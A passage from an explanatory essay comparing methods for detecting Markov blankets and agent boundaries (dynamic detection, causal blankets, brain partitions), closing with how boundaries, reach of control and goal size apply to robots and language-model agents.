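Suppose, for example, that an element has a speed of 0.9, and the summaries predict speeds of 1 for the object, 0.5 for the boundary and 0 for the environment, with a typical error of 0.25. If all three labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the element belongs to the object would be 77 per cent. But suppose it certainly belonged to the environment a moment ago, and that elements of the environment join the boundary 10 per cent of the time and otherwise stay put. The element cannot have moved straight to the object, and the probability that it belongs to the boundary is 95 per cent. The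 real algorithm also uses later measurements, so an element that soon behaves like part of the object is more likely to have been in the boundary just before.

The labels and summaries are both unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. It updates the labels from the current summaries, then the summaries from the labels, and then adjusts the rules by which both change. It aims to lower a free energy, which penalises inaccuracy and complexity. This free energy belongs to the researcher's model of the data, so a low value doesn't mean that the object is inferring anything.

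The procedure can converge to different results from different starting points. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each test system, with 50 rounds of fitting per run, and reported the run with the highest score.

### Four test systems

The first test was a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that touch at rest. When the ball at one end swings into the row, the ball at the other end flies out. An earlier method, which looks for a fixed blanket in the forces between the balls, always found one object centred on the middle ball, whichever balls were moving.

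The dynamic algorithm found two divisions. In the more common one, the moving balls on either side are the object and the still balls are the environment. A ball joins the boundary only for an instant during a collision, so the boundary is usually empty. In the other division, the still balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on the right is the object, and a ball swinging on the left is the environment.

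Both divisions match ways people see the toy, as a single pendulum that jumps from side to side or as two sets of balls that interact. But they differ in where they place the object. When the left-hand ball is in the air, it is the whole object in one division and part of the environment in the other.

Beck and Ramstead used a simulated burning fuse to test whether the algorithm could follow something that keeps replacing its material. They simulated 200 flames, recording the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and both the burnt and the unburnt fuse as the environment. When one flame went out, its object label disappeared. In some runs, the algorithm instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these runs had lower scores.

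This is a good answer to the claim that blankets can't describe flames, because it gives the flame a boundary that moves along the fuse. It is weaker evidence that flames really have blankets. The algorithm rules out direct influence between the object's summary and the environment's in every model it fits, so any boundary it returns will have this property. A stronger test would compare the fitted model's score with that of a model that allows such influence, but none of the four tests does this.

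The third system was a Lorenz attractor, in which a single point moves chaotically around two loops. The algorithm labelled the point "object" on one loop, "environment" on the other, and "boundary" as it passed between them. Since the system is a single point with nothing enclosing it, the labels divide up the point's history, and a boundary found this way need not separate one region of space from another.

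The last test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel one another and form something like a cell. The algorithm was allowed up to 11 objects and used five: an initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Because these include two stages of the same membrane and two of the same nucleus, five is neither the number of parts present at one time nor the number of nested levels. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels as the structure pulsed.

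The algorithm found parts that a person would recognise, without anyone marking them beforehand, but it did not label the whole cell as an object with the nucleus and membrane as its lower-level parts. This is not a failure by Beck and Ramstead's standards, because they were looking for separate objects in a shared environment. A measure of the cell's extent, however, would need the larger boundary too.

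### What the user still chooses

The user of this algorithm doesn't draw the boundary, but does choose:

- which elements to measure, and which of their properties
- the maximum number of objects
- how many numbers each summary contains
- how many "roles" each label can have, meaning different ways for elements to depend on the same summary
- the prior probabilities and the form of the equations

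The roles matter for the fuse because its burnt and unburnt sections behave very differently, although both count as environment. The model had 12 roles available, and the algorithm typically used about seven. The complexity penalty can therefore remove parts of a model that aren't needed to explain the data, but it can't make up for measurements that weren't taken.

The equations in the tests are also simpler than the systems they describe. They treat changes in the summaries as linear and let labels change at rates that don't depend on what the boundary is doing. As a result, Beck and Ramstead write, the algorithm divides systems sensibly but "cannot be relied upon for prediction". This limitation is significant because Beck and Ramstead attach no metaphysical significance to the labels and justify them by their usefulness for prediction, generalisation and data compression.

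*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) makes the user's purposes an explicit part of the search. Possati extends Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to find what kind of surface an object would need to do a certain job, whereas product designers usually decide to make a cup and then adjust its dimensions. The designer specifies requirements, such as an outer temperature between 40 and 55 °C for an espresso cup or between 22 and 38 °C for a travel mug, and the program penalises blankets that don't meet them.

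The experiments use simulated cups with 30 points from top to bottom. Each point has seven measurements, including its temperature, curvature and wall thickness. With the same simulated measurements for one double-walled cup, the espresso requirements most often produced a blanket of three points, while the travel-mug requirements produced one of 21. When Possati made all the points nearly identical, so that the data favoured no particular boundary, the espresso requirements produced a blanket of six points and the travel-mug requirements one of three in every run.

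In another experiment, Possati raised the target outer temperature from 25 to 80 °C in small steps. The blanket contained two points until the final step, when it jumped to 11, although the cup's outer surface was at about 83 °C throughout.

These figures are weaker evidence about Markov blankets than they seem, because the program doesn't check whether the chosen blanket screens the inside from the outside. To save computation, it assigns each point by comparing its average measurements with the average for each label, and then applies the penalty. This groups similar points. The simulator contains a known blanket, but the experiments show how the result changes with the requirements, not how often the program recovers that blanket.

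Possati doesn't claim to have measured a self. A cup is inert, and Possati says the models compatible with its blanket belong to the designer. Without any requirements, Possati's method reduces to Beck and Ramstead's, so the results don't show that theirs is arbitrary, but they do show how much a preference can change a blanket's size when the data are weak. The priors in Beck and Ramstead's algorithm could have a similar effect, so anyone using it to measure extent should check whether changing the priors changes the answer.

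### Causal blankets

In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) instead start with a system already divided into two parts, X and Y, and work out what passes between them. The active variable is the least information about X's past needed to predict Y's next state as well as possible, given Y's own past. The sensory variable is the least information about Y's past needed to predict X's next state as well as possible, given X's own past. Together they form the causal blanket.

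One finds the active variable by grouping all histories of X that lead to the same predictions about Y. Suppose X is a thermostat and Y is the room it heats. The thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and otherwise leaves it as it is. It also has a clock display. Histories that differ only in what the clock showed lead to the same predictions about the room, so they go into the same group. Only whether the heating is on or off matters, so the active variable has two values.

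The sensory variable has three values (below 19 degrees, 19 to 21, and above 21) because the thermostat responds in the same way to every temperature within a range. A room at 19.4 degrees has the same effect on the thermostat's next state as one at 20.8.

This definition doesn't require a steady state. It also allows memories like the squirrel's, because a causal blanket only has to account for each side's influence on the other's next state. Rosas and colleagues prove that every process with two parts has a causal blanket, and that it is unique except for the names given to its values.

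A causal blanket is unique only for a given division of a system into two parts. A system of 30 elements can be divided this way in 536,870,911 ways, and each division has its own causal blanket. The existence of a blanket therefore can't show that a division separates an agent from its environment. Even two parts that have no influence on each other have a blanket, though its variables never change.

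To compare divisions, Rosas and colleagues use integrated information, which measures how much the two parts depend on each other from one moment to the next. They split it into two terms:

integrated information = information transferred between the parts + dependence that remains between their next states once both pasts are known.

The causal blanket carries all of the transferred information but none of the remaining dependence, so their total, the integrated information, doesn't determine how much passes through the blanket. For example, in one pair of coins, X is a fresh toss at each step and Y copies X's previous result. In another pair, X and Y show the same fresh toss at the same moment. Both pairs have 1 bit of integrated information per step, but all of it passes through the blanket in the first pair and none does in the second, because neither coin's past helps to predict the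 other. A large remaining dependence is therefore a sign that describing the system as an agent and an environment acting on each other leaves out much of what connects them.

The remainder can also come from how someone recorded the data. Suppose X changes at random on the hour and Y copies it within a minute. Readings taken every second show X influencing Y, but readings taken once an hour, at half past, show only that X and Y always agree. The same system therefore produces transferred information in the first record and a remainder in the second.

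A small remainder doesn't identify an agent either. In a step-by-step simulation of the four beads, each bead could respond to its neighbours' previous positions and receive its own independent knock. The next positions are then independent of one another given all the previous positions, so the remainder is zero for all seven ways of dividing the beads into two groups, including the unlikely grouping of 1 and 3 against 2 and 4. Integrated information can count against a division, but here it gives no reason to prefer one.

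### Whether the methods agree on what they measure

The procedure that Friston and colleagues used to group patches of brain is a third way to find blankets. Unlike the other two, it produces nested blankets. The table compares all three on the points that matter most for measuring an agent's extent.

| Method | Boundary under a different description | Size and levels | Evidence from interventions |
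|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic detection | two rival boundaries even for one description of the cradle | number of elements with each label; no nested levels | varied starting conditions, but no test of the boundary |
| Causal blankets | unchanged if values are renamed; can change with the timing of measurements | amount of information; no nested levels | none; the results are proofs |
| Repeated grouping of brain patches | many possible partitions | width in millimetres; four levels | varied stimuli, but no test of the boundary |

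None of the three has been shown to return the same boundary when a researcher measures different variables. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their own partition is one of very many. They suggest, among other things, comparing many partitions and looking for shared patterns. This seems more promising than looking for a single best partition, because a feature that appears under many reasonable choices is less likely to result from any one of them.

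The sizes these methods produce aren't comparable. Counting labelled elements gives a width for a flame if the elements have positions. A causal blanket gives an amount of information, which would be the same for a thermostat in a cupboard and one in a concert hall if both responded to the same temperatures. Only the brain study gives both a width and a number of levels, though just for parts of one brain.

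In the brain study, the researchers did manipulate what the person saw, and they found effects at all four scales. One large-scale pattern in the visual areas responded especially strongly to motion. These results do not show that holding a blanket's states fixed would keep the stimuli from affecting the states inside it.

Despite their name, causal blankets don't remove the need for such experiments. Rosas and colleagues caution that if some of the system is unobserved, the variables in a causal blanket predict the future but may not show what an intervention would do. An unrecorded change in the weather could make one house's temperature useful for predicting another's, even if heating the first would have no effect on the second.

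*Discovering Agents* (2022) instead describes an algorithm that uses interventions to build a graph of how variables influence one another, and another that identifies the agents in that graph. This is a more direct way to determine which systems are agents than searching for blankets. But the resulting graph shows decisions and their consequences, not an agent's physical size or how many selves are nested within it.

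### When the designer draws the boundary

Engineers usually already know where a robot's sensors and motors are, so de Vries assumes a blanket, made up of the sensors' states and the control signals, that separates the robot's internal states from its surroundings. For an artificial agent, how the internal states represent those surroundings is also "a design decision".

A designed interface isn't automatically a Markov blanket. De Vries notes that a drone's computing budget shrinks as its battery runs down. Cold air can weaken a battery, so the weather could slow the drone's processing without acting through its cameras. The original list of sensors would then have missed one way the environment affects the drone's internal states, though the designer could count the battery's charge as another sensory state.

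Robots could still be a good test of detection algorithms. Researchers could record a robot's components and surroundings, withhold the wiring diagram, and see whether an algorithm recovered the interface between the robot and its surroundings. They could then check the result by blocking a sensor or disconnecting a motor. Success would show that the method can find a known boundary, which can't be shown by agreement with human intuition about a toy or a flame.

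A robot's body also gives its boundary a location. *Physical AI* (2026) says that an agent's body determines part of its "operational boundary", because it determines some of what the agent can sense and do. It contrasts such agents with digital ones, which act mainly on information, for example by running code or calling a software service.

Papers on where a digital agent ends tend to define the boundary rather than discover it. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) equates the agent's Markov blanket with its perception and action states. For agents built on large language models (programs trained to predict text), *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases the boundary on control. It defines the environment as an external module that the agent can't modify, excluding the prompts and working memory that the agent can directly change.

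The rule based on control gives strange results if we apply it literally. If an agent can edit someone's calendar, the calendar would not be part of the agent's environment. An agent usually can't change its own language model's weights while it is working, so the rule would make them part of its environment, which few people would accept. The word "external" prevents the second result, but we can apply it only if we already know what is outside the agent.

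The four-way division describes a loop between sensing and acting, which a language model may not have. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued in *Predictive Minds* that language models fitted the theory of active inference except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, and expected that this might soon change. An agent that runs code, reads the error message and tries again now has such a loop. Its inputs and outputs can serve as sensory and active states, whether or not they form an exact blanket.

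Enclosed physical extent means very little for software of this kind, because an operator can move a program to computers in another building without changing what it does, or run identical copies in several countries. One can still list the variables inside the program's interface or calculate how much information the interface can carry, but neither measures physical distance.

An agent's reach of control is still meaningful, although its interface doesn't determine it. Suppose two copies of the same program receive and send text in the same format, but one has an account that can only read a calendar, while the other's account can also operate the heating in a hundred buildings. The second copy can change far more of the world, even if the two have identical internal workings and interfaces. If an administrator cancels the second copy's password, its reach shrinks while the program stays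 the same.

The size of an agent's goals also remains meaningful, and is easier to specify in time than in space. A program that keeps a website running for a year has a goal that lasts a year, even if the site moves between servers on different continents. An experimenter could estimate how far ahead the program works by disrupting the site in various ways and seeing which problems it corrects and which it prevents.
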